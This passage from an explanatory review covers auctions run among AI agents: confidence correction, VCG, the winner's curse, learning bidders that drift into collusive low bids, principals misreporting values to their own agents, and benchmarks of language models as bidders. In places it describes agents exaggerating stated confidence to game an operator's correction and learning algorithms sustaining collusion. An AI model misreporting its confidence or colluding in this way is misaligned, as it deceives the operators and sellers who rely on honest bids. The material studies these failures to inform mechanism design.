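| Questions | Single model | Auction, stated confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
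|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (figures in papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With uncorrected confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five sets. The corrected auction did better on all five, but only slightly on SciCode, where the correction relied on data from competitive programming instead of scientific code. AIME has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, 1.2 points of the gain came from telling the system the right answers as it went along, which is rarely possible in practice. Breaking questions into steps also accounts for part of the gain.

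*Agora* has no payments, so its models gain nothing by winning. If they were paid, an agent could learn to exploit the correction by stating low confidence on test questions it could easily answer, so that the system would later adjust its figures upwards. Even a sincere agent would have a reason to exaggerate. If A believes its chance of success is 95% and knows the operator will reduce that to 50%, it will think it is losing profitable work and may claim 99%. The correction is safer if it relies on outcomes that are expensive for the agent to fake, such as its success rate on paid work.

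Some agents cannot put a number on their costs but can say which of two options they prefer. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) ask each agent to compare pairs of possible allocations. They estimate the agent's costs from its answers, then apply VCG to the estimates. The answers may be inconsistent, but the probability that an agent prefers an option must rise with its gain from that option, according to a standard formula.

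Because the estimates are imperfect, an agent may gain by lying, but only up to a limit that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. An honest agent's loss has the same limit. If the market runs for many rounds and the comparisons continue, the average gain from lying per round approaches zero.

Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market in which an operator paid households to adjust their heating. After 1,000 comparisons, a household that answered as if its cost parameters were 0.2 higher than they were could gain up to 0.22 when the operator paid the estimated costs, but only 0.01 under VCG. A thousand questions would be too many for most households, though not for a program. The method averages out random errors in the answers but would not detect an agent that consistently misjudges its costs.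 The proofs assume that the costs are a weighted sum of features the operator already knows.

### The winner's curse

So far, the agents have had private values. Now suppose that three agents bid for a dataset that will be worth the same amount to each of them, because they would all sell access to the same customers. None of them knows that amount, but each has an estimate that is equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to $20 in either direction.

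Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is $10 too high on average. If the agents bid their estimates in a first-price auction, the winner overpays by $10 on average, a loss called the *winner's curse*. In a second-price auction the winner pays the middle estimate, which is right on average, so agents that bid this way break even on average.

The agents break even only because there are three of them. With n agents, the highest estimate is too high by 20(n − 1)/(n + 1) dollars on average, and the second-highest by 20(n − 3)/(n + 1), which is zero when there are three. The last column of the table shows how much agents should subtract from their estimates in the equilibrium of a second-price auction if they know nothing else about the value.

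| Agents | Naive overpayment, first-price | Naive overpayment, second-price | Correct reduction, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6.67 | −$6.67 | $0 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $0 | $6.67 |
| 9 | $16.00 | $12.00 | $15.56 |

To find the reduction, an agent asks what the dataset would be worth if the agent only just won, with its closest rival having the same estimate and everybody else a lower one. The more rivals have lower estimates, the more likely its own is too high, so the reduction, 20(n − 2)/n dollars, grows with the number of agents, n. In a first-price auction, the agents should subtract the full $20. With three agents, the average price is then $10 below the true value, compared with $6.67 below in the second-price auction. Revenue equivalence fails because the seller earns $3.33 more on average from the second-price rule.

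The second-price rule has lost its main advantage, because the right bid depends on how many rivals there are, how accurate their estimates are, how they bid, and whether the agents make the same mistakes. If all three agents run the same model on the same data, they arrive at the same estimate, so winning doesn't suggest that the winner's estimate was unusually high.

Overconfidence about tasks has a similar effect. If several agents are equally capable and cost the same, the one that overrates itself most will win. Adding bidders makes this worse unless the operator corrects their estimates.

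### When an efficient auction is still possible

If a dataset is worth the same to every agent, welfare does not depend on who gets it. Efficiency becomes a problem when values are only partly shared. Suppose agents A and B have each privately tested part of the dataset and scored it. A's value in dollars is its own score plus half of B's, and B's value is its own score plus half of A's. If A's score is 8 and B's is 4, the dataset is worth $10 to A and $8 to B.

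Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 2000 that a generalised second-price auction can be efficient in such cases. The agents report their scores, and the operator gives the dataset to the agent with the higher value. The winner pays what the dataset would be worth to it if its score were just high enough to win. A score of 4 would have been just enough for A to win, and the dataset would then have been worth $6 to A, so A pays $6.

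Honest reporting is an equilibrium here, even if the agents know one another's scores, but it is not a dominant strategy. If B falsely reports a score of 7, A still wins but pays $10.50 for a dataset worth $10. A would have done better to report a low score and lose.

The result holds only if a single number sums up what each agent privately knows, and that number affects the agent's own value more than its rivals' values. To see why the second condition matters, suppose that only A can test the dataset, and that if A's score is s, the dataset is worth s dollars to A and 2s − 5 dollars to B. When s is 3, the dataset is worth $3 to A and $1 to B, so A should get it. When s is 8, it is worth $8 to A and $11 to B, so B should get it.

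Let t be the extra amount that A pays if it wins instead of losing. A must prefer to win when its value is $3, so t can be at most $3. It must also prefer to lose when its value is $8, so t must be at least $8, and no payment satisfies both conditions.

Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that efficiency is generally impossible when an agent's private information has several parts. Suppose A knows the dataset's general quality, which matters to everybody, and its special usefulness to A. A values the dataset at the sum of the two, and B values it at its general quality plus $5.

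| Quality | Special use to A | Value to A | Value to B | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $2 | $10 | $13 | B |
| $2 | $8 | $10 | $7 | A |
| $7 | $2 | $9 | $12 | B |
| $2 | $7 | $9 | $7 | A |

In the first two cases, winning is worth $10 to A, so A will make whichever report gives it the better deal. It will report honestly in both cases only if winning costs exactly $10 more than losing, so that A is indifferent between winning and losing. The last two cases require the difference to be exactly $9, so no set of prices makes A report honestly in all four. An AI agent that has studied a dataset will usually know both kinds of thing about it.

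This impossibility applies to auctions that settle all payments when the bids come in. As Ramchurn and colleagues explain, Claudio Mezzetti showed in 2004 that a second stage can restore efficiency under reasonable assumptions. The operator allocates the dataset using the first reports, and the agents then report what they gained. If B gets the dataset and finds it worth $13, the operator can base A's payment on that figure, so A benefits from having reported the quality honestly. B's payment does not depend on its second report, so B has no reason to lie, but also no reason to be careful. If the operator can observe the outcome itself, it does not need the second report. Ramchurn and colleagues' mechanism therefore needs only one round of reports, because its payments depend on whether the task succeeded.

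## Testing agents that learn over many rounds

The guarantees for first-price and second-price auctions cover a single sale, but agents that buy computing time may face the same rivals thousands of times. An agent's bid today can then change what its rivals do tomorrow, and the proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction does not account for this. Agents may also choose bids by trial and error instead of reasoning about the rules, and a learning algorithm may never find the best bid even when one exists.

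Suppose agents A and B both value an hour at $1 and can bid from 5 to 95 cents in 5-cent steps. In a single first-price or second-price auction, both bid 95 cents. If the auction repeats, they can take turns winning. Under the second-price rule, A bids 95 cents and B bids 5 cents in odd rounds, and they swap bids in even rounds, so the winner always pays 5 cents. If either agent breaks the pattern, both bid 95 cents from then on.

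*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) calculates how patient the agents must be for this to work. With these bids in a second-price auction, neither agent gains by breaking the pattern if a dollar in the next round is worth at least 3 cents to it today. In a first-price auction the threshold is 63 cents, because the winner has to bid low to pay little, so its rival can outbid it cheaply. But when Banchio and Skrzypacz let simple learning algorithms do the bidding, first-price auctions suffered more from low bids, the opposite of what these thresholds suggest.

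### Q-learning agents

Their agents used *Q-learning*, a standard method of learning by trial and error:

1. For each possible bid, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total profit it will earn from now on if it makes that bid.
2. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.
3. After the auction, it updates the estimate for the bid it made.

The update is

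new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × [profit + γ × highest Q],

where α sets the speed of learning and γ the weight on future profits. Banchio and Skrzypacz set α at 0.05 and γ at 0.99. If both agents always bid 30 cents, each wins half the time and averages 35 cents per auction, so its estimate for that bid approaches 0.35/(1 − 0.99), or $35.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, using the $1 values and 5-cent bid steps described above. The agents kept no record of earlier bids, so they could not learn to punish a rival for a particular bid. Once the bids had settled, the average price was 95 cents under the second-price rule and 24 cents under the first-price rule.

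The low price costs the seller 71 cents per auction but doesn't reduce total welfare, because the hour is worth $1 to whichever agent wins. If the agents' values differed, the hour could also go to the agent that values it less. Banchio and Skrzypacz consider unequal values the most interesting question they left open.

To see why the two rules lead to different bids, suppose both agents are bidding 30 cents and one tries a higher bid. In a second-price auction, any higher bid wins and pays 30 cents, so an agent that has moved to 95 cents has no reason to come down. In a first-price auction, the agent learns that 35 cents is most profitable because it is just enough to win. Its rival starts losing, tries other bids, and may also settle on 35 cents. Both agents then win half the time again but pay more than before, so their old estimates of the profit from bidding 30 cents look better and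 they drift back to it.

To test this explanation, Banchio and Skrzypacz artificially pushed the agents towards lower bids, and the second-price agents then also tended to settle below 95 cents. Other explanations had less support. For example, the results hardly changed when agents could experiment only with neighbouring bids.

Revealing more information restored competition in the simulations, and first-price bids rose to about 90 cents. If the operator announces the lowest bid that would have won, as Google does, an agent can work out what every bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. When a rival moves to 35 cents, the agent's estimate for 30 cents falls immediately, so the agents no longer drift back. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with a memory of past bids might use the same information to collude.

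Adding a third agent was a less reliable remedy. It made low bids harder to sustain, but they returned when γ was 0.999 instead of 0.99.

### Whether the low bids last

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low first-price bids but found that the effect disappeared when the Q-learners had different settings or faced other common learning algorithms. Bids also did not depart systematically from equilibrium when agents' values varied from auction to auction, as they do in advertising.

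*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) varied many settings at once, including the number of bidders, the speed of learning and the payment rule. The table shows how much revenue rose, as a share of the average, between the lowest and highest numbers of bidders tested. *Contextual bandits* are learning algorithms that use what the agent observes before each bid, and *pacing* algorithms spread a budget over many auctions.

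| Bidding software | Gain from more bidders | Rule that earned more |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | 11% | Practically equal |
| Q-learning, varying and related values | 12% | Second-price, slightly |
| Contextual bandit (LinUCB) | 29% | Second-price |
| Contextual bandit (Thompson Sampling) | Less than 29% | Second-price |
| Pacing, first type | 27% | First-price |
| Pacing, second type | 18% | First-price |

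Among agents without budgets, the number of bidders affected outcomes more than the payment rule or any setting of the algorithms. Rawat measured only outcomes and did not try to explain why bids were low. The simulations ran for at most 100,000 auctions, a tenth as many as Banchio and Skrzypacz used, so they are weaker evidence of where bids finally settle.

Xu and Zhao (2026) prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that, under both payment rules, competitive bidding is the only outcome that survives in the long run if Q-learners keep experimenting at a very low rate. However, the time needed to reach it grows faster than exponentially as agents put more weight on the future.

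The update rule helps to explain the delay. Suppose both agents in a first-price auction usually bid 30 cents, and one tries 95 cents. It earns 5 cents and adds 99% of the $35 it expects from going back to 30 cents, so its estimate for 95 cents moves towards $34.70. But if both agents kept bidding 95 cents, each would average 2.5 cents per auction, for a total value of only $2.50. When the agents outbid each other until they reach a bid they have overestimated in this way, they earn less than they expected and both drop back. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, bidding became competitive in a manageable time if at least one agent stopped trying unprofitable bids.

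Principals may prefer agent settings that keep bids low. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), two principals each choose how often their Q-learner experiments. Conjeaud proves that, under either payment rule, both principals earn more in every equilibrium than they would from competitive bidding.

A principal can always earn some extra profit by using an agent that never experiments, though the gain can be small. Against a rival that experiments, such an agent settles on a bid of 95 cents and wins outright whenever the rival tries a lower bid. If this happens in a tenth of first-price auctions, the agent's average profit rises from 2.5 to 2.75 cents. In Conjeaud's simulations of other games, principals tended to choose more experimentation than was best for them jointly, which weakened collusion but didn't end it.

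Whether agents bid low depends heavily on their software and on how long it runs. A useful test would run the bidding programs that customers use together, give them unequal values for the resources, and last at least as long as the real market will.

### No-regret learners

A second family of algorithms, called *no-regret learners*, comes with a mathematical guarantee that an agent's *regret* per auction shrinks towards zero, whatever its rivals do. Regret is what the agent would have earned from the best single fixed bid, chosen in hindsight, minus what it earned. If it earned $300 in 100 auctions and the best fixed bid, $4, would have earned $350, its regret is 50 cents per auction.

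Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the present theory. The best-known method, called exponential weights or multiplicative weights, works as follows:

1. The agent gives every possible bid the same weight.
2. In each auction, it picks a bid at random, with probability proportional to the bid's weight.
3. It then works out what each bid would have earned, and multiplies each weight by (1 + ε) to the power of that profit divided by the largest possible profit.

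The small number ε sets how fast the agent learns. The agent must choose its bids at random, because a rival that could predict every bid could make each one a poor choice in hindsight.

With k possible bids, n auctions and a largest possible profit of h, the average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n) if the agent chooses ε well. For 19 bids, a largest profit of $1 and 10,000 auctions, this bound is 3.4 cents per auction. An agent that sees only the result of its own bid has to estimate what its other bids would have earned, and the corresponding bound for a standard algorithm of this kind is 20 cents. Announcing the lowest winning bid therefore helps these agents as well.

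### Lying to one's own agent

A principal normally tells its agent what a resource is worth and lets the agent bid. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked whether principals should tell their agents the truth. In their model, two no-regret learners with fixed values bid repeatedly for the same kind of item, and neither may bid above the value its principal reported.

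Suppose one principal in a second-price auction reports a value of $1 and the other reports 50 cents. The first agent soon learns to bid above 50 cents every time. After that, the second agent earns nothing from any bid, so it has nothing more to learn and its bids stay spread between zero and 50 cents. In the simulation, the first agent won almost every auction and paid about 27 cents on average, instead of the 50 cents it would have paid if both agents had bid honestly.

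This gives principals a reason to lie. If a principal values the item at 40 cents and its rival reports 50 cents, the principal's agent always loses when the principal reports honestly. If the principal reports $1 instead, its agent always wins and pays about 27 cents, so the principal gains about 13 cents per auction. The item then goes to a principal who values it at 40 cents instead of one who values it at 50, so a fifth of the possible welfare is lost. Lying is risky because the principal would lose money if the rival's agent bid high enough.

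In a first-price auction, the losing agent keeps learning because the winner lowers its bid until the loser can profitably outbid it. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the pattern of bids settles down, the agent with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the lower value. This is effectively a second-price auction in which the values principals report to their agents are the bids, so principals do best to report their true values. The proof covers *mean-based* learners, such as exponential weights, which rarely make bids whose past results are clearly worse than those of the best bid.

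Q-learners bid low in first-price auctions, while no-regret learners pay too little in second-price ones, so the ranking of the two payment rules is reversed. One reason is that these no-regret learners can see what every bid would have earned. Q-learners given the same information also bid competitively in first-price auctions. The studies also assign values differently. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both agents the same value, so neither was permanently outbid.

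Kolumbus and Nisan expect the revenue loss to be smaller in real advertising, which has many bidders whose values vary. They also cite earlier work by Feng and colleagues, in which agents learned to bid honestly in second-price auctions after a long opening phase of random bids. An operator could offer such a phase before real money is at stake.

The first-price rule may lose its advantage when several resources are for sale. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction of two advertising slots, one half as valuable as the other, between two principals with equal values. In equilibrium, one principal exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other reports 54% of its true value. Together they keep 89% of the welfare. The seller gets the other 11%, compared with 31% if both principals tell the truth.

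*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that in a second-price auction, the principal who values the item most can gain by making small payments to the other principals' agents, which then learn to bid zero.

### What low regret guarantees

The 63% welfare guarantee for first-price auctions also applies to no-regret learners. Its proof requires only that no agent would gain by switching to a certain bid based on its own value. A no-regret learner meets this condition on average over many auctions, apart from its remaining regret. Average welfare is therefore at least 63% of the best possible, minus the sum of the agents' regrets per auction. If the higher of two agents' values is $1 and each agent's regret is 3 cents per auction, the guarantee is 57 cents. If values change between auctions, each agent needs low regret compared with a rule that sets a bid for every value,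 which is harder to learn.

Q-learners have no such guarantee. Two of them that always bid 25 cents for a $1 item earn an average of 37.5 cents each, but a fixed bid of 30 cents against the same rival bids would have earned 70 cents. As Hartline explains, a Q-learner treats each bid's results as coming from a fixed distribution, although its rival is learning too.

Second-price auctions have no such guarantee, even for no-regret learners. In one equilibrium, an agent overbids and its rival bids zero, yet neither has any regret. Kolumbus and Nisan prevent this by banning bids above the reported value. With this ban, if the bids of two mean-based learners settle, the agent with the higher reported value always wins, but agents may misreport their values.

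The welfare guarantee also does not cover revenue. When every agent has no regret, their bids over time form a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no agent could have done better by always making the same bid. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two agents that value an item at $1. In each first-price auction, both bid the same amount, which is zero, 46, 64 or 73 cents equally often. Each agent averages just over 27 cents, and no fixed bid would have earned more than 27. The seller averages only 46 cents per item.

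A stricter measure, *swap regret*, detects this pattern. It measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing each of its bids with another every time it made that bid. In the example, an agent that bid one cent whenever it had bid zero would have won all those auctions instead of half. Adding a cent to each of its four bids would have gained it an average of 26 cents per auction, so its swap regret is large although its ordinary regret is zero. Kolumbus and Nisan note that agents with low swap regret reach the competitive price in a first-price auction for one item.

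Low swap regret also protects an agent from manipulation. An opponent can exploit a mean-based learner by making one action look good for a long time and then changing its behaviour, because the learner keeps choosing that action until its average results reflect the change. A seller that plans ahead can take nearly all the gain from such a buyer. Hartline shows that in games with fixed, known payoffs, nobody can exploit a learner with low swap regret in this way.

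Hartline also describes a test, designed for sellers' pricing algorithms, that estimates swap regret from market data without inspecting the code. Halving the regret the test allows roughly quadruples the number of rounds it needs. The test can miss overpricing when the sellers' costs are unknown, because a high price could be competitive if the seller's costs are high. An auction operator would have the same difficulty, since an agent that always bids 24 cents looks much like one whose value is 25 cents.

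### Budgets and return targets

A budget can make truthful bidding a mistake even when the agent knows every future price. Suppose an agent values each of two slots at $10 and has $6 to spend. The slots are sold in consecutive second-price auctions, where the highest rival bids are $6 and then $3. If the agent bids its true value of $10, it wins the first slot, gains $4, and has no money left for the second. If it bids $5 each time, it loses the first slot, buys the second for $3, and gains $7.

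Advertisers' agents face this problem constantly. Bichler and colleagues describe a rule, derived by Tunuguntla and Hoban (2021), for an agent that wants the most total value from its budget. It bids

b = v/λ,

using the same number λ in every auction. It then wins wherever a dollar buys at least λ dollars of value. Suppose three slots come up in turn, worth $6, $10 and $4 to an agent with $6 to spend, at prices of $4, $5 and $1. Bidding the full values while money lasts wins the first and third slots, worth $10 together. With λ at 1.8, the bids are $3.33, $5.56 and $2.22, and the agent wins the second and third slots, worth $14.

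The right λ depends on prices the agent hasn't seen yet, so pacing software has to learn it. The software raises λ when the agent is spending too fast and lowers it when the agent is spending too slowly. When one agent changes its bids, its rivals face different prices and have to adjust too. In a *pacing equilibrium*, every agent's λ is right given the others'. Rawat reports that, in this literature, first-price auctions have a unique pacing equilibrium and stronger welfare guarantees, which fits the higher first-price revenue in the simulations.

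Low bidding to save money can look like collusion, and Rawat warns operators not to confuse the two. In these simulations, an operator that mistook low bids for collusion and switched to a second-price auction would have lowered its revenue.

A return target can instead push bids up. Suppose an agent has to buy as much value as possible without spending more in total than that value. It values each of two slots at $10, and the highest rival bids are $2 and $15. It can buy both for $17 and meet its target, because together they are worth $20 to it. It therefore bids above its value for the second slot. If the rival's $15 bid was its true value, the slot goes to the agent that values it less, and $5 of welfare is lost.

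Equilibria for agents with such goals are hard to compute, so Bichler and colleagues used learning algorithms to find them, and the bids again settled at an equilibrium. They found that the second-price rule can earn more from agents that maximise return on investment, the reverse of Rawat's result for pacing agents. This is probably because pacing agents adjust their bids to use up a budget, while agents that maximise a ratio can do well by spending little. An operator therefore needs to know what its bidders' software maximises before it can predict which rule will earn more.

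### Sequential auctions for jobs with several steps

Auctions can also coordinate a job that several agents work on in turn. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, each agent buys the unfinished job from the previous one, does some work on it and sells it on. The last agent collects the reward for the finished job. If a good first step makes the job easier to finish, later agents will pay more for the job, so part of the final reward reaches the agent that did the first step.

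The design builds on Chang and colleagues (2020), who proved that with second-price auctions, the best plan for the whole job is an equilibrium among agents that each maximise profit on their own transactions. To pass the full value back without a subsidy, they assumed that every agent has an exact copy. The two highest bids are then equal, so the winner pays its full value and makes no profit. Real firms would have no reason to take part on those terms or to copy their own agents.

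In the newer paper, the Google DeepMind team therefore studied similar but not identical agents under three payment rules. Suppose an unfinished job is worth 88 cents to the buyer and 80 cents to the seller, and both bid honestly. Under the second-price rule, the buyer pays 80 cents, the seller receives 88 and the platform pays the difference. Under a "credit-conserving" version, the buyer pays 80 cents, all of which goes to the seller. Under the first-price rule, the seller receives whatever the buyer bids, so the buyer has a reason to bid less than the job is worth to it.

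All three rules fail if a step has only one possible buyer. In a simulated translation market, the second-price platform had to pay an 88-cent subsidy at one such step, on a job with a $1 reward. Under the credit-conserving rule, the seller got nothing, and under the first-price rule, the lone buyer lowered its bid almost to zero. Agents earlier in the chain could no longer cover their costs and dropped out. This left other steps with a single buyer, and the market collapsed. With several agents with slightly different costs at each step, the market recovered and found the cheapest route, which cost 4 cents.

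In the first-price auctions, each agent used a small neural network to estimate the job's value and one of four methods to decide what fraction of that value to bid:

- **Mirror descent** lowers the fraction after a win and raises it after a loss.
- **Thompson Sampling** keeps a probability distribution for the lowest winning fraction and bids a random draw from it. Even when the distribution is centred correctly, half the draws are too low.
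- **The Bayes-optimal method** uses the same kind of distribution but picks the fraction with the highest expected profit. It can get stuck on low bids, because it expects to lose with them and each loss seems to confirm its forecast.
- **PPO**, a general reinforcement-learning method, compares each profit with a running average of past profits. When competition increases, even a win can look disappointing beside earlier profits, so the agent bids too low.

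Only mirror descent and PPO kept the translation market working when each step had two agents, but all of the methods did when each step had four.

The team then tested markets of language models on two kinds of research question. In News Market, agents searched separate collections of invented documents, and in HotpotQA, each of ten agents held one paragraph. All the market agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model.

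| Method | News Market: success | Cost per task | HotpotQA: success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite alone | 48.4% | 0.03¢ | 84.8% | 0.04¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 78.8% | 1.06¢ | 91.2% | 1.68¢ |
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.10¢ | 85.0% | 0.34¢ |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.05¢ | 58.0% | 0.29¢ |

On News Market, the auction with mirror descent performed almost as well as the stronger model at a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it did no better than the same cheap model working alone and cost eight times as much. In a separate test on difficult mathematics, agents bid for the right to check and improve an answer. The auction solved 74.8% of the problems, compared with 72.6% when a single model decided whether an answer needed more work.

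These markets were not fully decentralised, because on the research questions a central model scored each agent's usefulness from 0 to 10 before every auction, and the agents based their bids on those scores. That model accounted for about half the cost on News Market and 94% on HotpotQA. The software also forced agents to bid honestly under the second-price and credit-conserving rules, so the experiments do not test whether agents would learn to do so.

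## Testing language models as bidders

A learning algorithm needs many auctions before it bids sensibly. A language model can bid in its first one, because it can read the rules and its principal's instructions. Nobody can derive its bids from a known formula, though, so a principal or operator who wants to know how it will bid has to test it:

1. Assign the model a value, such as $30, and tell it to maximise its profit.
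2. State who wins and what the winner pays.
3. Collect bids for many different values.
4. Compare each bid with the theoretical one.

The first step comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers tell people what an item is worth to them and pay them their profit. This sets the bidder's goal, so its errors show how well it handles the auction's rules.

### Five models in seven kinds of auction

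*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2026) tested five models in this way. Three copies of the same model bid against one another. In the basic test, their values were spread evenly between $0 and $49. Each copy was prompted for a short plan and then a bid. Each auction was independent, so the models could not learn from earlier results.

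The score is the average error as a percentage of the average theoretical bid:

100 × (average distance between bid and theoretical bid) / (average theoretical bid).

With three bidders, an agent with a $30 value should bid $20 in a first-price auction and $30 in a second-price auction. An agent that always bids its full value scores 50% in the first-price auction, while one that bids at random between $0 and $49 scores 67% in the second-price auction.

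GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini reasons at length before answering, and Llama-3-8B is a small open model. Shah and colleagues estimated the human scores from summary statistics in published experiments. "Related" values are private values with a shared component, so they tend to rise and fall together. A dash means there were eight or fewer usable bids.

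| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 27.1% | 0.08% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.20% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 53.1% |
| Ascending, exits visible | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.7% | – | – | – |
| Ascending, exits hidden | 5.8% | 0.5% | – | 1.3% | – | – |
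| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 59.5% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 14.8% | 32.3% |

With private values, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts. The other large models, like people, came much closer to the theoretical bid when the best strategy was to bid their value. Llama-3-8B did worse under the second-price rule, where its score was close to that of random bidding.

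The models often erred in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions with private values, about 92% of people's wrong bids are too high. Among bids that differed from the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's, 94% of Llama-3-8B's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude's were mostly too high. In first-price auctions, the three large models without extended reasoning bid too close to their values, as people do.

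These errors cost a principal much more under the first-price rule. If an agent values an item at $30 and its two rivals bid as theory predicts, its best bid earns $3.75 on average under either rule. Bidding 27.6% too much in a first-price auction lowers that average profit to $2.73. Bidding 8.7% too little in a second-price auction lowers it only to $3.67, because an error that small rarely changes who wins.

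In a separate test of 15 rounds, GPT-4o's errors were no smaller in the last five rounds than in the first five, even though it had access to all the earlier bids and results. Its score also depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In second-price auctions with private values, it scored 8.7% at the main setting, 14.8% at a lower one and 12.9% at a higher one. A test should therefore use the same settings as the eventual bidding agent.

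Four of the five models did worse under both payment rules when the item was worth the same unknown amount to everyone and each bidder had only an estimate. The fifth, Llama-3-8B, did worse only under the first-price rule. Bidders in this setting have to allow for the winner's curse. The table below shows the average profit of winning GPT-4o agents.

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
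| 4 | −$2.54 | $1.30 |
| 5 | −$4.40 | $0.07 |
| 6 | −$5.46 | −$2.82 |
| 7 | −$5.55 | −$2.83 |

With seven bidders, no winner in the first-price auctions made a profit. These losses are better evidence than the common-value scores, because the paper's formula for the theoretical first-price bid suits values drawn from a range much wider than the errors in the estimates. In these auctions, the values ranged only from $20 to $29, while an estimate could be wrong by $20.

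### Why a rising price is easier

The ascending auctions were *clock auctions*, in which the price rose in 50-cent steps and each agent chose at every step whether to stay. An agent's best strategy is to stay until the price reaches its value, just as its best strategy in a sealed second-price auction is to bid its value. People follow the best strategy more reliably in clock auctions, and in 2017 Shengwu Li proposed an explanation.

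Li calls a rule *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever an agent might depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. Suppose the hour is worth $10 to agent A and the price stands at $6. If A plans to stay until $10, the worst it can do is gain nothing, which is also all it would get by leaving now. Once the price has passed $10, A loses nothing by leaving and would lose money by winning. A therefore never has to consider what its rivals might do.

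The sealed second-price auction fails this test. An honest bid of $10 may gain A nothing, while a bid of $13 gains $10 if the rival bids zero. To see that honesty is best, A has to compare its two bids separately for each bid the rival might make.

The language models also made smaller errors in the clock auction than in the sealed auction. When bidders' values were related, GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7% in the sealed auction to 0.8% in the clock auction when agents could see others drop out, and to 0.5% when they could not. Claude's fell from 9.6% to 5.7%, and Gemini's from 8.0% to 1.3%. The clock figures cover only agents that dropped out, because a winner never reveals its limit.

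*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that all four models it tested bid closer to their values in clock auctions than in sealed second-price auctions. In the sealed auctions, they bid an average of $0.50 to $5.30 below their values, and some bids were off by $10 to $20. In the clock auctions, the average shortfall was $0.10 to $1.20. The agents left at the right price equally often whether or not their written reasoning mentioned the rule of staying in while the price is below their value.

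A clock auction has practical drawbacks. An agent with a $49 value may have to make 98 decisions instead of one. GPT-5-mini stated the correct strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so Shah and colleagues recorded no clock bids from it, and it would have bought nothing in a real auction.

A simpler option is to keep the sealed auction but describe the bid as the price at which the agent would automatically drop out of an ascending clock auction. Shah and colleagues tried this wording on four models, including Gemma-3-27B, an open model outside the main group.

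| Model | Error, usual wording | Error, clock wording | Bids within 2% of value, usual wording | Bids within 2% of value, clock wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% | 22% |

The clock wording roughly halved the errors of GPT-4o and Gemma. It slightly lowered Claude's average error, but far fewer of Claude's bids were close to its value. It nearly doubled Gemini's error. Shah and colleagues attribute this to Gemini already being close to truthful, which would explain why it didn't improve but not why it got worse. An operator should therefore test a new wording on every model it expects to take part.

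The closing rule also affected when agents bid. In a simulated online auction, each agent set a maximum bid and could raise it over ten periods. With a fixed deadline, the eventual winner made its last increase in the final scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late change of leader, this happened in 2 of 30.

### Newer models, and errors that the outcome hides

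The newest model in Shah's main group, GPT-5-mini, dates from August 2025, so the scores of the other four are weak evidence of how the best agents of late 2026 would bid. Tests of newer models mostly measure profit rather than how far each bid is from a theoretical one.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had models compete for customers in simulated auctions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the main test, where conditions were stable apart from one shock. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the most when customers behaved adversarially, although GPT-5.4 won slightly more auctions. In a third setting, GPT-5.4 won 71% of its auctions but made only $2.50 per win. Opus 4.6 and Gemini each made more than $6 per win and about three times GPT-5.4's total profit. An agent with a high win rate may therefore be charging too little and reducing its principal's profit.

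A model update can also change how an agent bids. Opus 4.7 submitted 1,756 bids of zero in these tests, while Opus 4.6 submitted none. A principal should repeat its tests whenever its agent's model changes.

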